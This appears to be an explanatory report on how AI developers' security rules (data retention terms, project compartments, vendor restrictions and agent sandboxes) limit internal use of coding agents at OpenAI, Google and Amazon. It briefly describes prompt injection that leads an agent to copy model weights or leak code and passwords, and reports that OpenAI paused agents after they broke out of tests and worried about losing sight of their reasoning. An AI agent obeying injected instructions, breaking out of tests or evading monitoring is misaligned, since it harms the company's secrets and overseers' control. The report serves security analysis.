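# How information security rules limit the use of AI inside AI developers

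## What AI developers protect and how that limits their use of AI

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and Anthropic. Their engineers also use AI to write software, and a developer will often use a new model on its own projects before customers can buy it, a practice called internal deployment. Much of this use now happens through coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands to finish a task.

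A coding agent is more useful the more it can see, but AI developers have a lot of information they want to keep secret. They therefore limit which models and vendors their staff may use and what agents may do. These security rules might slow AI adoption more at AI developers than at ordinary software firms, because AI developers have more to hide. Or they might not, because a developer owns its model and need not send its code to anyone else. There is little evidence either way. Few companies publish their internal rules in full, so outsiders rely on the companies' own posts and figures and on press reports citing unnamed staff. Companies may also impose the same restrictions for reasons other than security, such as cost, contracts, the promotion of in-house products and fear of the harm an agent might do.

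### The assets and how each can leak

Model weights are the numbers that a trained model consists of, and whoever copies them can run the model. They make a very large file: a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The size helps the defender. A company can keep the file on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers, and a thief has to get in and then move terabytes out. (A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without the file, by training its own model on the outputs, which is known as distillation.)

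Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to build a model, have no such protection. They include the model's architecture, training recipe, data mix and experimental results. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that a valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code, a diagram or a short conversation. Participants in their workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The same recipe may also be in a code repository, a design document, a chat log and the heads of the people who wrote it, and each copy can be stolen in a different way.

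Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen method gives the thief an advantage in every later model, provided that the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that estimate, a method that puts a rival a year ahead cuts the computing power it needs for the same result by roughly two thirds. Many methods give a shorter lead, because someone else discovers them within weeks.

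Unreleased results are algorithmic secrets that are easy to overlook. A competitor can learn which approach works from a half-trained model's test scores, and what to skip from a record of failed experiments. Such material collects in draft papers, abandoned code branches and saved copies of partly trained models. Training data resembles both weights and algorithmic secrets, because a full dataset is bulky but a list of its sources and their proportions fits on one page.

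AI tools may not be the main source of this risk. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's earlier report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for algorithmic secrets, including leakage through code assistants. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people: bribed employees, former employees, and researchers who talk too freely at conferences. These are judgements rather than counts of incidents, and the workshop took place in May 2025, before coding agents had reached their present scale. Still, they are a reason for caution about any claim that secrecy requires a ban on AI tools, since a company could ban every agent without reducing its largest exposure.

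### One request through a coding agent

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer opens Claude Code in the folder that holds a training program and types "fix the failing tests". Information could leak at each of the steps that follow, which Anthropic documents in some detail.

The agent can read the files in the folder and its subfolders, the recent history of changes, a file of standing instructions, and notes it saved in earlier sessions. It can also use any outside services the engineer has connected. The danger is that an agent can see more than the person using it should. Many companies practise compartmentalisation, giving each person, and that person's agents, access only to the projects the person is cleared for. If a company gives one shared assistant access to its entire codebase, the assistant's suggestions may reveal a secret method to an engineer who has no clearance for it. Brass-Gershovich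 and colleagues describe this failure. An agent that runs with one engineer's own access rights avoids this form of the problem.

Claude Code then sends the engineer's request over an encrypted connection to a server, because the program runs on the laptop but the model does not. The model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which Anthropic says includes file contents and command outputs. The server therefore also receives the contents of every file the agent opens. The engineer has not picked those files, and Anthropic tells users they don't need to specify which ones to read. If a settings file in the folder contains the training recipe, the recipe can leave the company during a routine repair.

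The model then replies with an action, such as running the test suite, and Claude Code carries it out on the engineer's machine. By default, it has the same access to that machine as the engineer. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the engineer can access the weights, so can the agent, and it can copy them with a one-line command even though two terabytes of weights would not fit into a prompt. An outsider could also trigger the copying through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page, which the model then follows as if the user had written them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used this method on GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, to extract source code and passwords from private repositories.

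The command's output goes back to the server, the model picks another action, and the cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times. Error messages and test logs are sent too, and those from a training program may contain the results of an experiment.

Claude Code leaves copies of code on the laptop and on Anthropic's servers after the work is done. It writes each message, command and result to an unencrypted text file on the laptop and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, keeps the file for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Anyone who steals or infects the laptop would find the relevant code and the discussion of it in one place. Anthropic's standard retention period on its servers is also 30 days for business customers. Some copies last longer because a user agreed to send them. When an engineer uses the feedback command to report a fault, Anthropic receives the whole conversation,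 including code, and keeps it for five years. The web version of Claude Code exposes code earlier, because Anthropic clones the whole repository to a machine it manages.

### What data retention terms promise

The vendor receives the code in any case, so much depends on its data retention terms, the contract clauses that set how long it keeps a customer's prompts and code and whether it may train on them. Under its standard terms, Anthropic does not train generative models on business customers' code or prompts unless they opt in. OpenAI makes the same commitment to customers who use its models through its API. It keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it.

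Some customers can get stricter terms, called zero data retention, under which the vendor processes the prompt and returns the answer but stores neither. There are exceptions. Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag a breach of the usage rules, and it may keep data where the law requires it. It also keeps the results from its safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests for misuse. These terms do not cover an engineer who signs in with a personal account.

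Such terms lower the risk. If the vendor stores no copy, a hacker, a court or a curious employee of the vendor can obtain far less later, and the ban on training removes one way a customer's method could appear in another customer's answers. But the vendor's server still has to process the code in readable form, and the customer largely has to trust that the vendor deletes it. The terms also don't cover the transcript on the laptop or the commands the agent runs there. Short secrets are the hardest to protect because a single exposure can reveal the whole secret.

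In 2026 the terms also became harder to get for the strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it required at least 30 days' data retention by default on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so the company wants a period of stored data to examine. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, required customers to turn on data sharing with the model's provider before they could use certain models.

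OpenAI tried to turn the difference to its advantage. In August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across requests while the company keeps no prompts or responses. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies. Within weeks, the trade press reported a change in Anthropic's policy, which CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated. In November, Anthropic still listed 30 days as the default retention period for these models. It temporarily offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for internal applications, until a new scheme could let customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible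 for zero retention. A company that insists on zero retention may therefore have to wait for the newest models or do without them.

### Rules on models, vendors and agents

Companies respond to these risks with three kinds of rule, and the kinds differ a good deal in how much work they hold up.

Some rules limit which AI models staff may use. Microsoft adopted one in June 2026, the day after the release of Fable 5. According to The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, Microsoft employees could not select the model in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, although Microsoft was already selling it to customers. Employees could still use every other Claude model because those ran under zero data retention. Reuters, citing the same report, added that Microsoft's lawyers were still evaluating Anthropic's requirements. Windows Central's *Anthropic's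 new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the concern that a rival company could see flagged data during an investigation. All three accounts rely on The Verge's unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Microsoft's motive was also mixed, because it was concerned about customers' data as well as its own secrets.

A vendor rule specifies which outside companies may receive code. For example, it might let staff send code to Anthropic through the company's account, and to no other AI vendor. Software can enforce part of this rule. Anthropic offers administrators a setting that requires employees to log in through the company's own organisation, so that their sessions fall under the contract the company signed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a much stricter measure among those for defence against leading state-backed hackers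 (the fourth of RAND's five security levels), which is to disallow every code assistant that does not run locally. A developer that uses only its own model on its own servers has no outside vendor to restrict.

Agent permissions, the remaining kind of rule, set what an agent may read, change, run or connect to without asking a person. OpenAI (2026) has published the settings it uses for Codex internally. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. It may connect to approved internet addresses but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example blocks one address outright, pastebin.com, where anyone can post text for others to read. Engineers must sign in through OpenAI's own workspace, and the company logs their prompts and the agent's actions. Administrators can set such limits so that users cannot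 override them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

OpenAI says it wants to keep routine work fast. Codex may look up the status of a code change without asking anyone, and a second AI system approves many of the requests to act outside the sandbox, so engineers are interrupted less often. The block on pastebin.com seems meant to prevent leaks, while the limits on where Codex can write protect against an agent deleting the wrong files as much as against leaks. OpenAI also says it tracks how often the sandbox blocks an action or prompts for approval. Those figures would be a fairly direct measure of how much the rules slow work down, but OpenAI's post does not give them.

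### Four senses of slower adoption

"Slower" can mean several things here, and a company may be slow in one sense and fast in another.

The most obvious effect is that staff start using a tool later. A rule that holds up a tool for legal review lengthens the adoption lag, which is the time between the tool becoming available and staff using it for a given share of their work. Microsoft's rule on Fable 5 is a mild example, since employees could keep using the other Claude models in the meantime.

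Adoption is also slower if fewer staff take part. A company might give an agent to the people who build its website but not to those who train its models. Or it might give the agent to everyone but keep it out of certain repositories and datasets, so that nearly all staff count as users but the agent covers less of the code and data. For an AI developer, this limit on code and data may matter most, because its researchers would most like to speed up work on the code it guards most closely.

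Finally, security rules may limit agents' autonomy. An agent that has to stop for approval before each command saves less time than one that works alone for an hour. In the manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent asks before every file edit and command, while in automatic mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the engineer.

The usual measure of AI adoption is the share of employees who use AI. This share reflects late adoption and low user numbers, but not limits on what the AI is allowed to do. It can reach 100 per cent at a company that bars its AI agents from opening the training code and requires them to ask permission before running anything.

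## OpenAI: who may see research code and designs

A coding agent can usually open a file only if the engineer running it can, so its usefulness in research depends on who may see the research. Press accounts of OpenAI's rules differ. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had isolated its projects from one another. In November 2026 Reuters reported that it kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access to code could read it. Both reports relied on unnamed people who knew the company, and they may have described different parts of it.

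### Project clearance and the o1 model

A 2023 breach showed that OpenAI's designs could leak through staff discussions. A hacker broke into an internal forum and took details of the company's technology from posts, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, citing a New York Times story).

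McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* follows the Financial Times in dating the later tightening to the summer of 2024. OpenAI sped it up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed was partly distilled from its own. Restricting what teams can see of each other's work does little to prevent distillation, since a rival can collect outputs from the public product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not reacting to one incident.

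OpenAI's main control was "information tenting", its form of compartmentalisation. The best-known example is o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. While OpenAI was developing it, only cleared staff could discuss it in shared office space. Tenting also isolated the project's code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

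OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no connection to outside networks, and it let other internal systems reach the internet only with explicit approval. An agent on an isolated computer can't call a model that runs elsewhere, so OpenAI would have to install one inside the isolated system. On the other systems, an agent may well have a model to call, but it can't download a missing software package or look up documentation until someone approves the address.

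Staff told the Financial Times that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person said. Under a rule like that, an engineer who needs a single result from the o1 team must either join the whole project or go without, and the project's leaders have good reason not to let them join. OpenAI later relaxed the policy by clearing more people for the particular things they needed. The staff accounts are the impressions of a few unnamed people, without measurements, and they don't cover delays to AI agents.

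### Most of the code in one repository

The Reuters investigation, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, gives a very different impression. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many of those projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some staff had complained to senior leaders and the board, and a few came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

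*Reflections on OpenAI*, a first-hand account by an engineer who joined in May 2024 and left about a year later, supports part of this. It describes "a giant monorepo" and a company where almost all communication ran through Slack. It also describes OpenAI as very secretive, with several Slack workspaces that had different permissions. So OpenAI could have had both a large shared codebase and closed-off projects.

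The people who spoke to Reuters worried that AI agents had made this arrangement more dangerous. The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred a thief who had to read it unaided. An agent can quickly find the files that matter.

But the same ability also helps honest engineers. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes Codex as very good at finding its way around a large codebase. It also reports about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues, because teams tended to build their own. An agent that can read the whole repository could find an existing library and reuse it. If OpenAI split the repository into compartments, a thief's agent would find less, but an honest engineer's agent would also find less code to reuse.

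OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or the model weights. Nobody seems to dispute the claim about the weights, but accounts conflict on algorithmic secrets. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the monorepo held the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*. Outside security researchers got into an employee's ChatGPT account in July 2026 and could read code through it because the account was connected to the repository, according to the same article. Outsiders can't tell how valuable that code was, so the absence of weights is only partly reassuring.

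OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, according to the company and one of Reuters' sources. Another person said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. If that is right, measures of AI adoption would miss the effect on product development, because those engineers may use agents all day while building fewer products. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, argued that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security and says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

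### What an agent loses inside a compartment

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that answers employees' questions by searching the company's data tables, code, documents and Slack messages. Research, engineering and finance staff use it. Its access to data is "strictly pass-through", meaning it can query only the tables that the person asking already has permission to use. If the person lacks access to a table, the agent reports this or uses other data that the person may see. Databricks, a data software company, uses the same design for its agents.

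A hypothetical case illustrates the effect. An engineer asks an agent why a training run has become unstable. The loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training, keeps jumping. The agent reads the run's logs and recent code changes and finds that the jumps began after an update to a shared program that loads data. Another team installed the update a week earlier and saw the same jumps, and its logs show that it traced them to a wrong setting.

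If the engineer is allowed to read those logs, the agent can search them for the same error, compare the two runs and propose the corrected setting. If the other team works in a tent, the agent might ask for the logs and be refused. The engineer then knows that something relevant exists and can ask for access, or ask a member of the other team to share only the setting.

A worse outcome is that the search system silently omits restricted files. The agent finds no earlier case and tests possible causes one by one, each test using expensive computing power. It may eventually find the right setting, after repeating work the company had already paid for, or it may settle on a wrong explanation that fits the logs it can see. A visible refusal avoids this but reveals to the engineer that a restricted project exists, which may itself be a secret.

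Waiting for clearance also matters more as agents get faster. Suppose the repair takes an engineer eight hours by hand and an agent one hour, and access to the logs takes four hours to arrange. The wait lengthens the manual job from eight hours to twelve, and the agent's job from one hour to five. The agent then makes the job only 2.4 times faster, compared with eight times faster under open access. The engineer can do other work during the wait, so the real loss may be smaller.

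An example from Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much missing information can slow an agent. They asked their assistant how many people use ChatGPT's image generator. It took 1 minute and 22 seconds when it could use its memory of earlier corrections, but was still working after more than 22 minutes when it couldn't. The company chose this demonstration, and the agent lacked memory rather than permission, but an agent that can't see another team's notes is in a similar position.

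Some agents have wider access than any ordinary employee. OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report in The Information based on one unnamed person. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team enters the text, and the system suggests which files or channels held the information and shows who could open them. The tool needs access across compartments to do this, so anyone who controls it or breaks into it can search across them too.

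### An arrest and three dismissals

An agent with inherited access cannot show employees anything they are not allowed to see, but they can still misuse what it does show them. Prosecutors allege such misuse by Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 and accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times story, identifies the tool as Codex. In that account, prosecutors say he asked it for internal context about one meeting, such as Slack messages.

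Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and the trial should begin in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). The charge concerns the recording device, not the searches. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

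Even if the allegation is true, the tool may have shown him only what he could have found by hand, though it would still have saved him hours of reading messages. Dividing information into compartments would limit such a search, but it would also limit an engineer with an innocent question about the same meeting. Another defence is to record what people ask, which doesn't slow honest users. Records can't prevent the first misuse, but in this case prosecutors could cite the questions.

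OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 in a case about secrets passed between people. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on keeping AI models under human control. OpenAI suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint. The Information had reported in September that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal, and dismissed all three a week later.

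OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the company had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the leaders' statement, which refers to a breach beyond what the researchers had described but does not specify it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

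The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni said he had sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had hired Greenblatt to help investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

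Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, so they can't tell whether it was enforcing a necessary rule or using secrecy to remove critics. A similar argument arose after April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had lost his job after raising security concerns with the board, which OpenAI denied. In the 2026 case, Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. That fear could slow safety research without changing how much anyone uses AI.

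Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the case is relevant to agents because an agent that inherits a person's permissions also inherits any that the company forgot to withdraw. A person might notice that a message was meant for someone else and stop reading, but an agent told to search the mailbox for context could include the contents in its answer.

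### Whether secrecy slowed AI use before 2026

If access was as broad as Reuters reports, secrecy probably didn't much slow OpenAI's use of AI on ordinary product code before the tightening of 2026. An engineer who could read most of the monorepo could, in principle, let an agent read it too. *Reflections on OpenAI* mentions several internal coding tools that were already working well by February 2025. OpenAI's data platform, which the in-house agent searches, had more than 3,500 internal users in January 2026 and about 4,000 by May, according to Xu and colleagues and to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. Those figures count people with access to the platform, not people who used the agent, but they don't suggest that OpenAI kept its data from most of its staff.

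The conclusion is much weaker for the most closely guarded research. An engineer's agent might have been able to read nearly all the product code but none of the o1 code. If OpenAI's reply to Reuters is accurate, the separate repositories held much of the work where faster experiments would have been most valuable. An agent also needs more than permission to read files, and the rule against unapproved internet access could have delayed its work even in code that everyone could see.

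Timing is another reason to expect little delay. OpenAI built o1 in 2024, before its engineers had coding agents that could do much unaided. Even in mid-2025, *Reflections on OpenAI* described models as able to work for minutes at a time but not yet for hours. By then OpenAI had begun to relax the all-or-nothing form of tenting. The strictest compartments therefore seem to date from a time when agents did little work, so they would have prevented little AI use even if access had been very narrow.

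The two accounts may also be biased in opposite directions. Reuters' sources included people who had long worried about weak security, and they described some of the broad access as past practice without giving dates. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it protects its secrets well. A count of how often agents were denied access in each repository, before and after the 2026 changes, would be better evidence than either account.

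A tent like the one around o1 would probably slow research more now, because agents can work for longer and use more of what they find. But OpenAI also paused some of its agents and restricted others in 2026 after they broke out of tests, so if agent use has fallen since the summer of 2026, secrecy isn't necessarily the cause.

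## Google and Amazon: rival coding tools by approval only

OpenAI makes Codex, so its engineers can use a leading coding agent without sending code to a competitor. Google and Amazon also build their own AI models and coding tools, but many of their engineers wanted a competitor's agent. Both companies have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell its Claude models to cloud customers, yet most of their engineers spent months or longer without unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude Code at work. Google and Amazon later relaxed their rules, but each kept Anthropic's model inside an environment the company controlled.

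### Google's rule and DeepMind's exceptions

In June 2025 Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google, emailed the company's software engineers telling them to use only internal AI models for coding. According to Sakshi Post's *Google Tells Staff to Get Approval Before Using External AI Coding Tools*, they also needed a manager's approval to use outside AI tools for other work, but *Google Mandates Use of Internal AI Models for Coding Tasks* (Sharma, 2025) says managers could approve outside tools for coding too. Google did later grant exceptions for coding.

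The main in-house tool was Cider, a coding platform that Google launched in May 2025. One of its models, Gemini for Google, was trained on the company's internal technical data, which no outside vendor could offer. Google still encouraged the use of AI in general, and at a company-wide meeting in July, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees to use AI tools because competitors were doing so.

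*Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story published in The Star, reported that most Google employees could not use Claude Code or Codex because of security concerns, but could request an exception if they showed a business case. This account, including the reason for the rule, comes from one unnamed former employee. Three former employees said that some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, did use Claude Code. Those teams worked on the Gemini model, internal applications and open-source models.

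The unequal access caused resentment. When staff raised it internally, one proposal was to take Claude away from everyone, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026). DeepMind objected strongly, and several of its engineers reportedly threatened to leave.

Google was meanwhile pressing its engineers harder to use AI. In 2025 managers wanted to see daily use, but reportedly did not count it formally in performance reviews. By April 2026 they did count it, a former employee told Bloomberg. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, adds that Google tracked use of an internal coding tool called Jetski, ran compulsory training and required AI for certain tasks. According to the same report, DeepMind engineers believed Anthropic's latest coding models were better than comparable Gemini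 models. Google kept most of its engineers from using Anthropic's coding tool even as it judged them on their use of AI.

Google rejected the suggestion that its staff were slow to take up AI. "We’ve seen tremendous adoption of our internal coding tools," a spokesperson told Bloomberg, adding that the tools were speeding up model development. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said in February that AI wrote about half of its new code. But Bloomberg's sources said some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. Both accounts could be true in a company of Google's size, and neither side gave figures for how many engineers used agents for substantial work.

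In mid-September 2026 Google gave engineers across the company access to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. Two employees told Business Insider about the change and a Google spokesperson confirmed it, according to Infobae. Engineers can use the model only inside Antigravity, Google's development environment for coding agents, and each has a quota. The spokesperson said that Gemini "remains our primary and foundational model for internal development" and that outside models are for specialised uses. KultureGeek points out that the change does not give engineers general permission to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

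### Amazon's preference for Kiro

Amazon released its own coding tool, Kiro, in July 2025. *Amazon renonce à l'exclusivité Kiro* explains that Kiro first prompts the user for a project's requirements, then turns them into a structured specification and writes code from it. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, with Amazon's software around them.

In October 2025 Amazon changed its internal guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). It briefly gave Claude Code the same label, then removed it after a reporter asked about it. In November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, sent staff a memo naming Kiro as the recommended tool. They wrote that Amazon would continue to support the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add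 more. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the memo, so the evidence for this rule is firmer than for Google's.

Amazon engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production code, the code that runs live products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. About 1,500 employees supported a call on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt the tool formally, which is evidence of demand but not of how common that demand was among Amazon's engineers. Some critics noted that Amazon expected them to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, its cloud service for running AI models. One wrote that customers would ask why they should trust a tool Amazon had not approved for its own use.

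According to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), Amazon answered that it had no explicit ban and only applied stricter requirements to production use. It also said that about 70 per cent of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January.

Amazon relented in early May 2026. Jim Haughwout, the vice president responsible for its developers' tools, told staff that Claude Code was available immediately. Codex would follow on 12 May, according to The Technology Express' *Amazon Expands Claude Code and Codex Access to Employees*. All corporate employees could use the tools, provided that both ran through Bedrock. A spokesperson still said that teams were "primarily using" Kiro and that 83 per cent of engineers used it, as Futurism's *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough* reported. That figure and the January one may not be comparable, since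 using a tool once in a month is a low threshold.

### Logs, credentials and the network path

Google and Amazon both opened access to rival coding tools through their own systems, but they replaced different parts of the vendor's product. The table compares both setups with an ordinary installation of Claude Code.

| | Claude Code with an Anthropic account | Amazon: Claude Code through Bedrock | Google: Claude Opus 5 in Antigravity |
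|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | Google's |
| Credentials | Anthropic's | Amazon's | Google's |
| Where the model runs | Anthropic's service | Amazon's cloud | Not public, probably Google's cloud |
| Who can log requests centrally | Anthropic, and the employer if it sets this up | Amazon | Google |

The agent program selects which files to open and what text to send to the model. If Google writes that program, it can block a certain repository from ever being sent to an outside model, and can change that rule the same day. A company that installs a vendor's agent is limited to the settings the vendor provides and has to trust each update.

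Credentials, the logins and keys that prove who is making a request, determine who can use the model and from where. When an engineer leaves, Google can cut off their access without Anthropic's help. It can also tie a login to one program. In the public version of Antigravity, Google forbids customers from reusing their credentials in outside agents such as OpenClaw and OpenCode, and has suspended accounts for doing so, according to Mynavi News' *Google Antigravity、AIモデルの役割分担を選択可能に* (2026). Customers who want to use Gemini in those agents need a separate key. A similar rule for staff would stop an engineer from connecting an unapproved agent to the approved model.

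The network path is the route a request takes from the engineer's machine to the model. If the model runs in the company's own cloud, the company can block direct traffic to outside AI services and treat any attempt to reach them as a warning sign. But if staff may send code to a vendor's servers, a leak to that vendor through a personal account looks much like normal work.

Central logs let the security team find out afterwards who sent a file to the model. They also create another store of secrets, but the company decides who can read it and when to delete it.

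How Google hosts Claude for its own staff isn't public, but the model most likely runs on Google's own cloud. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the same arrangement for customers, who sign in through Google. The spokesperson said that staff access was "aligned with our external Antigravity enterprise offering", which may mean that employees' requests take the same path as customers'. The phrase could also refer only to the choice of models.

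Anthropic's data retention terms, which were stricter for its Fable models, might apply even on Google's machines. Those terms could explain why Google's engineers got Opus 5 and not Fable 5.1, which was already out, but so could cost. Later, in October, Google added Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to Antigravity for its customers, according to GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026). It is not clear whether employees received them too.

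Amazon's arrangement gives it less control than Google's, because Anthropic's program still runs on the engineer's machine with the engineer's access. Bedrock changes where the code goes but does not stop the agent from running a harmful command. In December 2026, Amazon announced that customers with the tightest rules could run Claude inside their own data centres, which puts the model even closer to their data (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026).

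### Why the companies restricted rival tools

Some of the Google teams building Gemini could use Claude Code, while engineers on ordinary products could not. The Gemini teams handle the training methods and experimental results that a competitor would most like to have, so a rule made purely for security should have been strictest for them.

The exceptions could still be consistent with a security motive. Google may have judged that a better tool would help those teams most, and accepted a risk for them that it would not accept for tens of thousands of people. It can also supervise a few teams more closely, and it may have kept the most sensitive files away from the agent. None of the reports describes the conditions attached to the exceptions. But DeepMind's engineers also had bargaining power, as the threats to leave suggest, and that would explain the exceptions even if the risk was the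 same for every team. Either way, Google must have thought Claude Code was safe enough to use near some of its most important work.

Amazon's timing also counts against a purely technical explanation. In November 2025, the month of the Kiro memo, HKU SPACE's *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025), apparently a repost of an AWS guide, explained how companies could run Claude Code securely through Bedrock and recommended a ready-made setup that they could deploy in hours. A secure method therefore already existed, but Amazon did not offer its own staff Claude Code through Bedrock until the following May. A company with Amazon's volume of code and customer data may need a longer review than most, and Codex may have been harder to accommodate.

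Amazon's own product, Kiro, depends on Claude models, so Amazon's objection must have been to Anthropic's agent, the contract or the competition with Kiro, rather than to the models themselves.

Both companies require approval for rival coding tools largely because they want to improve their own. In its memo, Amazon told engineers that they "play a critical role shaping these products" and that it used their feedback to improve them. If its engineers all moved to Claude Code, Kiro would lose thousands of demanding testers. In 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks*, a Google spokesperson similarly called engineers' candid criticism of the company's tools "vital to how we build technology".

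This motive can also favour allowing rival models, provided that staff use them inside the company's own environment. Infobae notes that if engineers regularly choose Claude for a certain kind of task, Google learns where Gemini is weak. Engineers who work in Antigravity are also testing a Google product, whichever model they select. Google's interest in outside AI predates September. Analytics Insight's *Google’s Project EAT Aims to Boost Productivity in an AI-Powered Workplace* describes a leaked document in which one Google unit aimed to speed up its adoption of both Google's and other companies' AI.

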